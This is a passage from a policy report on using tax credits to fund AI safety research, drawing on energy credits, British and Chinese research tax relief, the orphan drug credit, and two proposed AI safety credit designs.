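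| Gift, if total gifts stay below the floor | $10.00 million | $10.00 million |

### The energy research credit as a model

Congress has already given energy research better tax credit terms. A company that pays an energy research consortium earns a credit of 20% of the whole payment, rather than only the part above a base amount, and contributions count as well as fees. At least five unrelated contributors must support the consortium in a year, and none may provide more than half of its money for energy research. Companies that hire universities, federal laboratories or small businesses to do energy research can also count 100% of the payment toward the credit, instead of 65%.

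If Congress copied these rules for AI safety, a $10 million payment to a safety consortium would earn a $2 million credit and cost $6.32 million after tax, compared with $7.43 million now. A contract with a university would cost as much as in-house research. Requiring several contributors would also make it harder for one developer to control the research agenda.

A safety credit copied from the energy research credit would have no base amount, so a company that already paid a consortium $50 million a year would receive $10 million a year without doing anything new. The research would also have to pass the ordinary tests for qualified research, including the link to the company's own business. The credit would therefore reward joint work on testing methods but probably exclude theory. To cover theory, Congress would also need to borrow the definition of basic research from Section 41(e).

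### What companies have given

Leading AI developers set up a joint fund in October 2023. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the fund received a little over $10 million from four philanthropic donors and from members of the Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 applicants, that shared more than $5 million. They included Apollo Research, for software that monitors AI agents for signs of scheming, and the California Institute of Technology, for a way to detect dangerous proteins.

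The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, runs a larger programme called the Alignment Project. The Institute launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million from funders including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, and added £12 million in February 2026. OpenAI provided $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) of the new money. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reported that the first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries and that a second round would follow that summer. But the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later reported that applications were closed and that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely.

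OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains why the company pays outsiders. OpenAI thinks AI developers are best placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of compute, but sees no such advantage in many other kinds of research. The fund it supports pays for projects in fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cryptography, and OpenAI has no influence over which projects are chosen. Much of this work resembles basic research as Section 41(e) defines it. But work done outside the United States earns no American research credit, so the tax system gives OpenAI little reason to support an international programme like this one.

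Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, announced a much larger gift on October 15, 2026. Carrillo (2026), in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*, describes it as $50 million of computing power a year for five years. It wouldn't qualify as a basic research payment, because it isn't cash and the research is in the UK. The gift may cost Nvidia less than its stated value, since Nvidia makes the chips. In November, OpenAI committed $2 million to research on AI and children, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). The research teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative results.

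Apart from Nvidia's, these sums are tiny compared with what AI companies spend. Even if only a tenth of Anthropic's $34.5 billion in operating expenses for the first nine months of 2026 paid for research, the entire AI Safety Fund would equal 0.3% of that research spending, and the £27 million Alignment Project about 1%. Anthropic was only one of several contributors to each.

Private donors can outspend the companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research, a single safety nonprofit, is funded by a $36 million grant, about as much as the whole Alignment Project. The grant came from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, whose next round of funding depends on two stock market listings. A listing could therefore increase outside safety research through shareholders' donations, even if the company's own grants stay small.

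### Why a uniform subsidy favours applied research

Most research credits pay the same rate for all qualifying work. In *Back to Basics*, Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde (2019) argued that a uniform rate can worsen the balance between basic and applied research. In their model, basic research can help many industries, while applied research improves products in one. They estimated the model using data from 2000 to 2006 on French companies, which reported their basic and applied research spending separately.

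Companies active in more industries devoted a larger share of their research to basic work, as would be expected if they could use more of its unexpected results. Akcigit and colleagues used this pattern and patent citations to estimate that companies fail to capture 68% of the benefits that basic research brings to other industries. In their model, companies do roughly the right amount of research in total, but too much of it is applied and too little is basic. Competition already pushes them toward applied projects, and a uniform subsidy increases the excess of applied research.

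The best policy in the model subsidises basic research at 49% and applied research at 11%. This would give companies a reason to relabel applied projects as basic, but the policy remains beneficial as long as they misclassify less than about half of their research. American law also favours basic research, but by much less and only when it is done outside the company. In the $10 million example, the credit is worth 12.6% for basic research at a university and 7.9% for in-house research, including basic research.

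Like the earlier spillover estimates, these rates leave out the value of preventing accidents. Akcigit and colleagues also divide research into basic and applied, which differs from dividing it into safety and capability. Under their policy, a company that discovered a new principle for making models more powerful could get the 49% rate, while a red team looking for dangerous faults in a finished model would get 11%.

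## British and Chinese evidence on research tax relief

A tax return shows how much research a company did, but not how much it would have done without the relief. To estimate this difference, called additionality, economists look for companies that are alike except for the tax rules they face. British and Chinese tax rules had sharp cutoffs that separated such companies, and researchers obtained tax records from both sides of each cutoff.

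### A size threshold in Britain

Britain introduced research relief for small and medium-sized companies in 2000 and for large ones in 2002. Unlike the American credit, it covered all qualifying research spending, not just spending above a base amount. From August 2008, a smaller company could deduct £175 from its taxable profit for every £100 it spent on research, while a large company could deduct £130. At the 28% tax rate of the time, the extra deduction was worth £21 to the smaller company and £8.40 to the large one. A smaller company that made no profit could take a cash payment instead.

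In the same reform, the government raised the size limits for the better relief. The limit on assets went from €43 million to €86 million, and the limits on sales and staff also roughly doubled. Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2020), in *Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?*, compared companies just below the new asset limit with companies just above it. A company with assets of €85 million is much like one with €87 million, so any sudden difference in their research after 2008 probably comes from the tax rules. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and its main equation is:

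Rᵢ = α + β × Eᵢ + f(assetsᵢ) + εᵢ

Rᵢ is company i's research spending, and Eᵢ is 1 if its assets in 2007 were within the new limit and 0 otherwise. The function f accounts for how research gradually increases with company size, and εᵢ covers everything else. β is the jump in research spending at the limit.

Companies could have distorted the comparison by reporting lower assets to qualify, so Dechezleprêtre and colleagues used assets from the year before the change. They found no unusual cluster of companies just below the €86 million limit. From 2006 to 2008, companies just below the limit did not spend significantly more on research than those just above it. From 2009 they did, by about £60,400 a year, in a sample that had averaged £74,000 before the reform.

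Even this understates the effect, because sales, staff and ownership also determined who qualified. Being under the asset limit raised a research company's chance of getting the better relief by about 35 percentage points. Dividing £60,400 by 0.353 gives an effect of about £171,000 a year for a company that got the better relief, which means its research spending more than tripled. However, the result rests on few companies, because only 329 of the 5,888 in the sample did any research in the three years after the reform.

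Companies' other expenses did not fall at the limit, so the extra research spending was probably not ordinary costs under a new name. Patents also rose, by about 60%, and the increase lasted until the data ended in 2015. The tax authority did not ask for patents, so companies had no reason to file them just to get the relief. The number of heavily cited patents rose by about the same proportion as the total, which suggests that companies were not simply patenting trivial ideas.

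The extra research also helped other companies. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues paired each company near the limit with others that patented in the same narrow field. In fields with up to about 200 companies, when the relief led one company to do more research, patenting at a closely related company rose about 40% as much as at the company doing the research. They found no clear effect in larger fields, perhaps because one mid-sized company has little influence there. This method would miss most of the benefit of published alignment research, which reaches other developers through papers rather than patents.

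These results are hard to apply to companies worth trillions of dollars. The relief had a significant effect only in industries where companies tend to be short of cash. Such companies have promising projects they cannot pay for, because lenders cannot easily judge research or seize it if a loan goes bad. Alphabet and Microsoft can pay for any safety project they want. A loss-making developer that depends on investors may be more like the British companies, but those companies could get the relief in cash, while a loss-making American developer mostly has to wait for it.

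The economists warned against extending their results to companies of every size. To estimate the whole British scheme's effect from 2006 to 2011, they assumed that large companies responded about a quarter as strongly as smaller ones. On that assumption, relief for large companies cost £660 million a year and produced £992 million of extra research, or about £1.50 per pound of relief. Relief for smaller companies cost £302 million and produced £991 million, or about £3.30 per pound.

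### A spending threshold in China

China's InnoCom programme gives a lower tax rate to high-tech companies that report enough spending on research. Since 2008, a company that qualifies has paid 15% tax on its profits instead of 25%. To qualify, it must spend a minimum share of its sales on research (6% for small companies, 4% for medium-sized ones and 3% for large ones). It must also meet conditions on its products and staff, and pass an audit. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied the programme in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, using the tax records of manufacturers.

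Crossing the threshold cuts the tax on all of a company's profit. Suppose a large manufacturer has sales of 1 billion yuan, a profit of 100 million and a research budget of 29 million, or 2.9% of sales. If it reports another 1 million yuan of research, it reaches 3% and can save about 10 million yuan in tax.

Many companies did this. When Chen and colleagues plotted companies by the share of sales spent on research, they found a spike at 6% among small companies, 4% among medium-sized ones and 3% among large ones. No group had a spike at another group's threshold. Large foreign-owned companies, which already had low tax rates before 2008, started to cluster at 3% only after the government withdrew that advantage.

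The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the companies far from each threshold to estimate how many would have been near it without the programme. They compared this curve with the real distribution and found that reported research in 2011 was about 25% higher among large companies in the affected range, 17% higher among medium-sized ones and 10% higher among small ones.

Bunching at a threshold shows that companies respond to the tax cut, but not whether they do more research or only report more. To distinguish the two, Chen and colleagues examined companies' administrative expenses other than research. Chinese companies record research as a type of administrative expense, alongside office equipment, business travel and managers' salaries. If a company relabels some of these costs as research, its other administrative expenses fall by the same amount.

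Other expenses did fall abruptly at each threshold. Among large companies, the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research they needed to report. For the manufacturer with sales of 1 billion yuan, other expenses would fall by 8 million yuan just as its reported research reached 30 million. The drop alone does not prove relabelling, because some companies may have cut their overheads to pay for research or begun to count research they had previously overlooked. But it is hard to see why either change would produce a drop at exactly 3%, 4% and 6%.

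Chen and colleagues then built a model in which a company can reach the threshold by doing research, by relabelling, or both. They estimated that 24.2% of all reported research was relabelled. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, who discuss an earlier version of the Chinese study, put the relabelled share of the additional research at about 30%. Most of the increase was therefore real, but a government that trusted the reported figures would have overestimated how much additional research its tax relief produced.

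The model also implies, unexpectedly, that when relabelling is easy, a tax cut with a threshold can buy real research more cheaply than a credit that pays on every dollar, because the tax office can concentrate its audits on the few companies that apply. A bigger tax cut or a lower threshold makes the policy less cost-effective by attracting less productive companies with more to gain from relabelling.

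A tax break for safety research alone would tempt companies to relabel capability research as safety research. The Chinese study could detect relabelling because the tax data listed research separately from other administrative expenses. Outsiders could not run the same check on AI companies unless the companies' accounts separated safety work from capability work.

### How strongly research responds to its cost

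Economists summarise results like these with an elasticity:

elasticity = percentage change in research spending ÷ percentage change in its after-tax cost

At an elasticity of 2, a 10% fall in the "user cost" of research raises research spending by 20%. (Strictly, the elasticity is negative because spending rises as cost falls, but the sign is omitted here for simplicity.) The user cost is what a dollar invested in research must earn each year to satisfy investors, pay any tax and make up for the research losing its value.

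In the British study, the more generous tax relief lowered the user cost of research by 27% and raised research by 107%, with both differences calculated as percentages of the midpoint between the two groups. Dividing 107 by 27 gives an elasticity of about 4.

| Evidence | Companies studied | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Older studies, according to the Congressional Research Service | Various | About 1 |
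| Recent studies, according to the Congressional Research Service | Various | 2 to 4 |
| Most other studies, according to Dechezleprêtre and colleagues | Mainly large | 1 to 2 |
| British study, main estimate | Assets near €86 million | About 4 |
| British study, only companies doing research | Assets near €86 million | 3.3 |
| British study, only companies unlikely to be short of cash | Assets near €86 million | 1.3 |

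The range partly explains why the Congressional Research Service gives such a wide estimate of how much research the American credit adds. Even the British figure has changed. In the first version of the study, Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2016) used the same reform and put the elasticity at about 2.6. The published version (2023) emphasises patents instead and rules out an elasticity of patenting below 2.

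An elasticity between 1 and 2 seems the best guess for the largest AI companies. Studies of large companies mostly find values in that range, and so does the British study for companies that probably had enough cash. But "large" in this research usually means listed on a stock exchange, and most listed companies are far smaller than Alphabet. None of the estimates is specific to the few companies that build the most advanced AI models.

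These elasticities also do not measure how safety research would respond if it alone became cheaper. A company might move researchers from capability to safety projects, so safety spending could rise by more than the elasticities imply while total research hardly changed. Safety spending might also respond less than they imply, because executives may base the safety budget on reputation or regulation and give little weight to its cost.

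### A $500 million safety budget

Suppose a profitable American company spends $500 million a year on safety research, and Congress introduces a credit worth 10% of that spending for all companies. If the credit reduces the company's deduction, as the existing research credit does, each dollar of credit costs the Treasury 79 cents and the after-tax cost of the company's research falls by 10%.

| Elasticity | Extra safety research | Credits paid | Net cost to the Treasury | Extra research per dollar of net cost |
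|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 million | $55.0 million | $43.5 million | $1.15 |
| 1.3 | $65 million | $56.5 million | $44.6 million | $1.46 |
| 2 | $100 million | $60.0 million | $47.4 million | $2.11 |
| 4 | $200 million | $70.0 million | $55.3 million | $3.62 |

In every row, $50 million of the credits goes to research the company would have funded anyway. At an elasticity of 1, that is 91% of the credits. The Treasury still gets slightly more than a dollar of new research for each dollar it gives up, because a modest discount on a large budget changes how much research the company buys.

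Relabelling and higher pay would both reduce the gain. If 30% of the extra $50 million were not real safety research, the Treasury would get $35 million of research for its $43.5 million, or 81 cents per dollar. If the credit raised pay enough to make safety research 5% more expensive, a budget of $550 million would buy only about 4.8% more work than before. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues thought higher pay was a minor problem in Britain, which can attract inventors from abroad, but it may matter more in a field as small as alignment.

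A credit only on spending above $500 million would avoid paying for the existing budget. At an elasticity of 1, it would cost the Treasury about $4 million. But nobody outside the company knows what it would have spent without the credit. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the existing American credit targets additional research no better than a flat credit would, even though it applies only to spending above a base amount.

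When a tax credit pays for research that would have happened anyway, the money passes from taxpayers to shareholders, so society as a whole doesn't lose it. Society does lose from the damage done by the taxes that fund the credit, and Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite an estimate of 40 cents per dollar. At an elasticity of 1, the credit would do about $17 million of damage and pay for $50 million of extra research, so society would gain if that research were worth more than about $67 million. The alignment project in the earlier example, which returned three times its cost, would easily meet that standard.

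### Error and fraud in British relief

The British study found little sign of relabelling around 2010, but HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, later found a great deal of money going to invalid claims. The number of claims roughly doubled from 43,665 in 2015–16 to 89,300 in 2020–21, according to the ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. HMRC at first estimated that error and fraud had cost £338 million in 2020–21.

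HMRC explained in 2023 that it screens all claims for research tax relief for risk but can examine only a limited number in detail. To better estimate the amount lost to fraud and error, it began to investigate claims picked at random. TaxWatch reported in *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023) that the new estimate for 2020–21 was £1.13 billion, more than three times the old one. In the scheme for smaller companies, the estimated rate rose from 5.5% of relief to 24.4%.

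"Error and fraud" covers honest mistakes and carelessness as well as deliberate cheating. HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* gives the common example of a company claiming for spending that was not part of its qualifying research. *Error and fraud in R&D tax credits* (2026), an economics blog post, cites a case involving claims for footballers' wages.

| Tax year | Error and fraud as a share of relief | Estimated loss |
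|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 16.7% | £1.13 billion |
| 2021–22 | 17.6% | £1.34 billion |
| 2022–23 | 9.9% | £759 million |
| 2023–24 | 6.4% | £493 million |

Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025) gives the figures for the middle two years. ABGI, a firm that advises companies on their claims, reports the latest estimate in its summary, *HMRC Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). For 2023–24, HMRC put the rate at 11.1% in the scheme for smaller companies and 3.2% in the scheme used mainly by large ones. It projects an overall rate of 5.3% for each of the next two years.

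These findings don't necessarily contradict the British study. The companies it studied had assets of around €86 million, so they were much bigger than most claimants, and its data on research spending end in 2011, before the surge in claims. It also tested whether research rose at the size limit, whereas HMRC tests whether each pound in a claim meets the legal definition. A company can do much more research because of the relief and still claim for some spending that does not qualify.

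The British government began reviewing its research tax relief in 2021. In July 2022, HMRC set up a unit to tackle abuse of the relief. It also doubled the number of staff who check claims. Companies must now send details of their projects with each claim, and some must give notice that they intend to claim. In April 2024, a merged scheme replaced the separate schemes for smaller and larger companies. Only smaller companies that make losses and spend heavily on research get more generous support. The merged scheme now covers Alphabet's safety research in London, which earns no American credit, as well as research by most small British companies.

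ABGI reports that HMRC credits these changes with reducing error and fraud. The changes may also have deterred some genuine claimants. HMRC has cut its estimate of relief for smaller companies in 2023–24 by about £920 million, though this could partly reflect better data or how it classified claims during the change of schemes. Losses from error and fraud were still large enough for the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government departments, to qualify its opinion on HMRC's 2024–25 accounts.

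HMRC's *Research and Development Tax Credits Statistics* (2025) put the cost of the relief at £7.6 billion in 2023–24 on £46.1 billion of research, or 16.5 pence per pound. The cost reached £8.0 billion in 2025–26, according to HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). If the projected error and fraud rate of 5.3% proves right, about £420 million of that went to wrong or fraudulent claims.

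## The orphan drug credit

British and Chinese tax relief rewarded research in general. The United States also has a tax credit specifically for testing drugs for rare diseases. Companies had neglected this research because trials are expensive and too few patients would buy the drugs to make it profitable. In the decade before 1983, they brought only ten drugs for rare diseases to market, according to the economist Wesley Yin's *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization* (2006). They had shelved others that might have helped patients, which people called "orphan drugs". Congress responded with the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. Advocates of an AI safety credit now cite the act as a precedent, the tax scholar Doron Narotzki notes in a review of one proposal.

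### Which drugs and costs qualify

A company must first ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to designate its product as an orphan drug. The disease must affect fewer than 200,000 people in the United States (U.S. Code, *Clinical Testing Expenses for Certain Drugs for Rare Diseases or Conditions*). A more common disease also qualifies if the company can't expect to recover its costs from American sales. Companies usually apply early, when they have little data. They need only a "medically plausible basis" for thinking the drug will work (Orr, 2023, *Congress Must Fix the Inflation Reduction Act*).

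The original law required a company to show that its drug would be unprofitable. Companies found this difficult and expensive to prove, and few responded. In 1984 Congress added the 200,000-patient limit, which a company can show it meets by citing published estimates of how common the disease is.

The credit covers human trials conducted after the FDA designates the drug as an orphan drug, so laboratory and animal studies don't count. A company that hires another firm to run a trial can count the whole payment, instead of the 65% that the research credit allows. Costs covered by someone else's grant don't count. According to Yang's *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction* (2022), trials abroad qualify only in special cases, such as when the United States has too few patients.

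The orphan drug credit has no base amount, so a company earns the same rate on every qualifying dollar. Congress set the rate at 50% and cut it to 25% starting in 2018. The table shows how the cut affected a profitable company with a $10 million trial, given that each dollar of credit reduces the company's deduction by a dollar.

| Year | Corporate tax rate | Credit rate | Cost after tax without the credit | Cost after tax with the credit |
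|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 35% | 50% | $6.50 million | $3.25 million |
| 2018 | 21% | 25% | $7.90 million | $5.93 million |

The after-tax cost of the trial rose by more than 80%. But the lower tax rate also let companies keep more of the profit from a successful drug, so the trial's appeal did not fall by as much.

### Seven years without a direct competitor

The Orphan Drug Act also gives companies market exclusivity. For seven years after the FDA approves an orphan drug, no competitor can sell the same drug for the same disease. *Special FDA designations for drug development* classes the credit as a "push" policy, which makes research cheaper, and exclusivity as a "pull" policy, which raises the reward for success. A company gets the credit even if the trial fails, but exclusivity is worth something only if the drug works and somebody pays for it.

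Exclusivity at first covered only drugs without patents, but Congress extended it to all orphan drugs in 1985. Because the credit and exclusivity arrived close together and apply to the same drugs, their effects are hard to separate. Yin thought exclusivity mattered little in the early years, since most orphan drugs had patents that gave broader protection. But companies could not carry unused credits into other years until Congress changed the rules in 1996, according to the FDA's *Tax Credit for Testing Expenses for Drugs for Rare Diseases or Conditions*. Before then, a start-up with no taxable profit gained nothing from the credit.

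### Yin's studies of clinical trials

*Emergence of orphan drugs in the United States* (Braun, Farag-El-Massah and colleagues, 2010) reports that the FDA designated 1,892 orphan products and approved 326 of them from 1983 to August 2008. Some of this development would have happened anyway, because the whole drug industry was expanding.

To allow for this, Yin compared 1,023 rare diseases with 148 that were uncommon but affected more than 200,000 Americans. He took both groups from a list that a patients' organisation had compiled soon after the Act, before companies could invent new disease categories to suit it. From trade publications he counted the new clinical trials for each disease in each year from 1981 to 1994. His model was, in simplified form:

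expected trialsᵢₜ = γᵢ × exp(αₜ + β × Rareᵢ × Afterₜ)

Here γᵢ is the usual level of activity for disease i, and αₜ captures changes that affected all diseases in year t. Rareᵢ is 1 for a rare disease and Afterₜ is 1 from 1984 onward, so β measures the extra growth in trials for rare diseases. Yin estimated β at 0.52. Since exp(0.52) is 1.68, the Act raised the number of new trials by 68%. The figure is 69% in the published version of the study, according to the Pacific Research Institute (2017).

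The raw counts show the same pattern. New trials for rare diseases rose from an average of 11 a year in 1981–83 to 72 a year in 1984–94, while trials for more common diseases rose from 19 to 70. But trials for rare diseases were already growing faster before 1984, from 7 to 16 in two years, compared with 15 to 24 for the others. If that was a trend, the 68% figure is too high, but it is hard to tell from such small numbers and only three early years.

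Yin also followed six diseases, including multiple sclerosis and AIDS, that became too common to qualify. After each lost its rare status, new trials for it fell by about 30% relative to similar diseases. The diseases lost that status in different years, so a single change in the industry can't easily explain the drop. But they lost the credit and exclusivity together, so this test doesn't separate the effects of the two either.

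If the 68% estimate is right, 100 of every 168 later trials would have taken place without the Act. Assuming that all trials cost the same, about 60% of the credits paid for trials that companies would have run anyway. This wasted share is smaller than the 91% in the earlier example of a 10% safety credit with an elasticity of 1, mainly because the orphan drug credit's rate was five times as high.

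The effect also depended on how many patients a disease had. *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin 2008) found a lasting rise in new trials for the more common rare diseases. For the rarest, companies seem mostly to have used existing drugs, after which the effect faded. Yin attributes this to the tax credit lowering costs without adding revenue, which makes it less effective where potential revenue is small. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than for the overall result. In the paper's 2006 draft, only nine of the 1,023 rare diseases had more than 100,000 patients, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

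### The cut from 2018

The credit became expensive as companies developed more orphan drugs. *House and Senate Pass Tax Overhaul* (Brennan, 2017) reports that inflation-adjusted claims rose from about $280 million in 2005 to about $1.5 billion in 2014. LAist's *House Republicans Aim to Eliminate Tax Credits for Orphan Drugs* reported that the Treasury expected the credit, if left unchanged, to cost $75 billion from 2018 to 2027. The House of Representatives voted to abolish the credit, the Senate voted to lower it to 27.5%, and the two chambers settled on 25%. Congress's estimators expected the cut to save $32.5 billion over the decade.

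The National Organization for Rare Disorders, a patients' group, had warned that abolishing the credit would mean 33% fewer new orphan drugs. Drug developers and policy scholars interviewed for BioCentury's *Not so bad* expected the smaller cut to have little effect, because companies could still charge high prices and had stronger incentives than the credit.

Very little research has tested either prediction. Yang's master's thesis at Emory University compared the number of drugs in development for rare and common cancers before and after the cut. Rare cancers did worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. The sample was small and covered only a few years, so the study may have missed an effect. Drugs also spend years in trials, and a company rarely abandons one halfway because its tax credit has shrunk.

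### Profitable drugs and subdivided diseases

The article *The US Orphan Drug Act* found that at least 9% of orphan drugs had reached annual sales of $1 billion or more. Two-thirds of these had more than one orphan designation. The consumer group Families USA (2025) complains that taxpayers subsidise an industry with gross profit margins above 80%.

Defenders of the credit can answer that a company doesn't know in advance which drugs will succeed, so the profits on successful drugs also have to pay for failures. Fewer than one in five of the products designated by 2008 had reached the market, though some were still in trials. *What happened with the Orphan Drug Tax Credit* (2021), by the biotechnology trade association BIO, objected to a plan to deny the credit to drugs already approved for another disease, noting that 95% of more than 7,000 rare diseases still had no treatment.

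This defence was stronger in 1983 than it is now. *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* argues that companies can charge more for a new orphan drug than they could then, so more projects should be worth doing without a subsidy. It also finds that many orphan drugs face little competition even after their patents and exclusivity expire. James Love, director of the nonprofit KEI, told RAPS (2017), an association for regulatory specialists, that the worst abuses came from exclusivity, which Congress left unchanged when it cut the credit. *The US Orphan Drug Act* proposes that companies repay the subsidy on drugs that turn out to be profitable.

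Companies can also make a common disease look rare by dividing it. Parkinson's disease affects far more than 200,000 Americans, but its late stages affect fewer, and the FDA gave orphan status to a treatment for those stages. Once a drug is approved for the small group, doctors may prescribe it to others with the disease, although the company may not advertise it for them. When Yin's six diseases became too common to qualify, trials for small subdivisions of them nearly quadrupled. Drugs approved for subdivisions of common diseases also tended to be prescribed much more than the size of their approved patient groups would suggest.

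Subdividing a disease can be medically justified, because patients with one form may need a different drug. Yin (2009), in *R&D policy, agency costs and innovation in personalized medicine*, found that drugs for subdivisions of common diseases made up half of the industry's response to the Act. He estimated that companies would have done only 10% of this work without the Act, and he called the waste modest. Some of the research that the Act prompted, though, was for markets that Congress hadn't meant to subsidise.

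### Britain's vaccine research relief

Britain introduced a tax relief in 2003 for research into vaccines and treatments for tuberculosis, malaria and HIV/AIDS. Companies could also claim for research they funded at charities and universities until August 2008, according to HMRC's *Corporate Intangibles Research and Development Manual*. The government halved the relief for smaller companies in 2011, withdrew it from them a year later, and abolished it for large companies in April 2017.

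By then, fewer than ten companies a year were claiming it. The government's policy paper, *Vaccine research relief* (2016), took this as a sign that the relief had little influence on companies' research decisions. It concluded that direct spending would be more effective and flexible, for example through the Ross Fund, a new public fund for work on infectious diseases. The paper did not compare research before and after 2003, or companies that claimed with companies that didn't. With so few claims, the relief can't have changed many companies' plans, but those that claimed it might still have done more research because of it.

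Take-up was most likely low because most people with malaria or tuberculosis live in poor countries and can't pay much for treatment. The relief made research cheaper but didn't make the resulting vaccine any easier to sell, which fits Yin's finding about the rarest diseases. The British subsidy was also smaller than the American one, which may have discouraged companies too. Before 2011 a smaller company could deduct an extra 40% of its costs, worth at most about 11 pence per pound at the 28% tax rate of the time. The American credit at its original rate saved a company about 33 cents per dollar in 2017, after the company lost part of its deduction.

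### Applying the model to safety research

Congress made the orphan drug credit work by tying it to the number of people who have a disease, which outsiders could check. Companies can't easily change that number, though they can subdivide a disease. Safety research has no equivalent number. A rule that covered research with no expected revenue would repeat the unprofitability test that companies struggled to meet in 1983. A list of eligible activities, like Britain's list of diseases, would be easier to apply to some work, such as testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. It would be harder to apply to interpretability, because a method for finding faults in a model may also help engineers make it more capable. For alignment theory, an inspector might have only a paper and the company's account of its purpose to examine.

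The FDA also does much of the checking that the tax authority would otherwise have to do. It designates the drug before the company can earn any credit, and it already oversees clinical trials to protect patients. Each trial therefore has a written plan and records that are hard to fake. This partly explains why companies gamed the definition of the disease rather than relabelling ordinary spending as trials. AI companies can usually run safety experiments without asking a regulator, so no comparable records exist. Congress could have an agency designate safety projects in advance, but the agency would need staff able to judge the work and access to research that companies prefer to keep secret.

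Orphan drugs have a paying market, which is the hardest condition to reproduce for safety research. Under the original 50% credit, a project had to return at least half its cost to the company, and under the current 25% credit it has to return at least three-quarters. The alignment project in the earlier example cost 10 and returned 6 to the company, so it would go ahead at 50% but not at 25%. At either rate, the company would not fund a proof that brings it nothing.

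Congress strengthened the market for orphan drugs by granting exclusive rights to sell them, but exclusivity would defeat the purpose of most alignment research. If one developer had the sole right to use a new training method for seven years, its competitors would have to release models without it. Direct public funding, which the British government preferred for vaccines and Arrow preferred for basic research, would pay for the method and leave every developer free to use it.

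## Two proposals for an AI safety research credit

Congress has never created a tax credit for AI safety research. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a simple credit that Congress could add to a budget bill in 2025. Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel, law professors at the University of Alabama, proposed combining a research credit with rewards for customers who buy safe products and repayments from developers whose products prove unsafe.

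### A credit for rising safety budgets

*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a two-page memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25% credit for "qualifying investments in AI security research and responsible development". Its case for the credit starts with OpenAI, which in 2023 promised 20% of its compute to a new safety team. Less than a year later the team no longer existed and both its leaders had resigned, one complaining that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Americans for Responsible Innovation blamed commercial pressure.

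A developer could claim the credit only if it spent more on such work than in the previous year. It would have to publish its findings, with redactions where security required them, and a policy explaining how it assesses risks, secures its systems and responds to incidents. The Treasury and the IRS would run the credit and could consult other agencies, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The credit would expire after ten years, which would give Congress an occasion to review it.

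The eight qualifying areas are governance, security, safety, bias and fairness, alignment, transparency, data privacy, and human-AI collaboration. "Safety" here means making systems robust and able to fail without causing harm, and "transparency" includes interpretability. The list does not require research to serve a particular product, so it could cover alignment theory that the existing research credit probably excludes. It could also cover work that does little to prevent serious harm. For example, a team that studies how people prefer to use a chatbot might claim the credit under human-AI collaboration.

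### All spending or only the increase

The memo contains no equation, and its wording leaves room for two readings. Either the company gets 25% of everything it spends once it passes last year's level, or it gets 25% of the increase. Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, an explainer for the same group, used the first reading. His fictional developer, Matrix, has $40 million of qualifying spending and receives 25% of all of it, or $10 million. As a formula:

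creditₜ = 25% × Sₜ if Sₜ is greater than Sₜ₋₁, and otherwise zero

Sₜ is the company's qualifying spending in year t. Haykel described the $10 million as income exempt from tax, which would save Matrix only $2.1 million at the 21% corporate rate. The memo proposes a credit, so the calculations below subtract the full amount from the tax bill.

The next table applies both readings to a company that spent $90 million in the year before the credit began.

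| Year | Safety spending | Credit on all spending | Credit on the increase only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $25 million | $2.5 million |
| 2 | $120 million | $30 million | $5 million |
| 3 | $120 million | none | none |

Haykel's formula would reward existing investment as well as new investment, although he argued that the condition about last year's spending makes the credit reward only new investment. If Matrix had spent $39 million the year before, $9.75 million of its $10 million credit would pay for research at the previous year's level.

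The condition also creates a threshold like the one in China's programme for high-tech companies. In year 3, the company in the table misses out on a $30 million credit because it did not increase its budget, though one more dollar of spending would have earned it. The threshold gives companies a strong reason not to cut safety research. A company that wanted to cut its budget from $120 million to $95 million would save more by raising it slightly above $120 million, because the credit would reduce its net cost to about $90 million.

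But the threshold penalises large one-time projects. Suppose a company plans to spend $100 million, $105 million and $110 million in successive years, then adds a $40 million experiment in the second year. The experiment raises that year's credit by $10 million. In the third year, the company's spending of $110 million is below the previous year's $145 million, so it loses a credit of $27.5 million. Overall, the experiment reduces its credits by $17.5 million, so the company would do better to spread the work out or skip it.

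Paying only on the increase would remove the threshold and most of the windfall, but it would also remove most of the incentive. The formula would be:

creditₜ = 25% × (Sₜ − Sₜ₋₁)

If a company whose spending grows every year spends an extra dollar this year, its credit rises by 25 cents. Next year that dollar is part of the base, so the credit falls by 25 cents. The company gains the use of 25 cents for a year, which is worth 1.6 cents at a required return of 6.8%. It could gain more by varying its spending. A company that alternated between $60 million and $180 million would collect $30 million every second year, while one that spent a steady $120 million would collect nothing.

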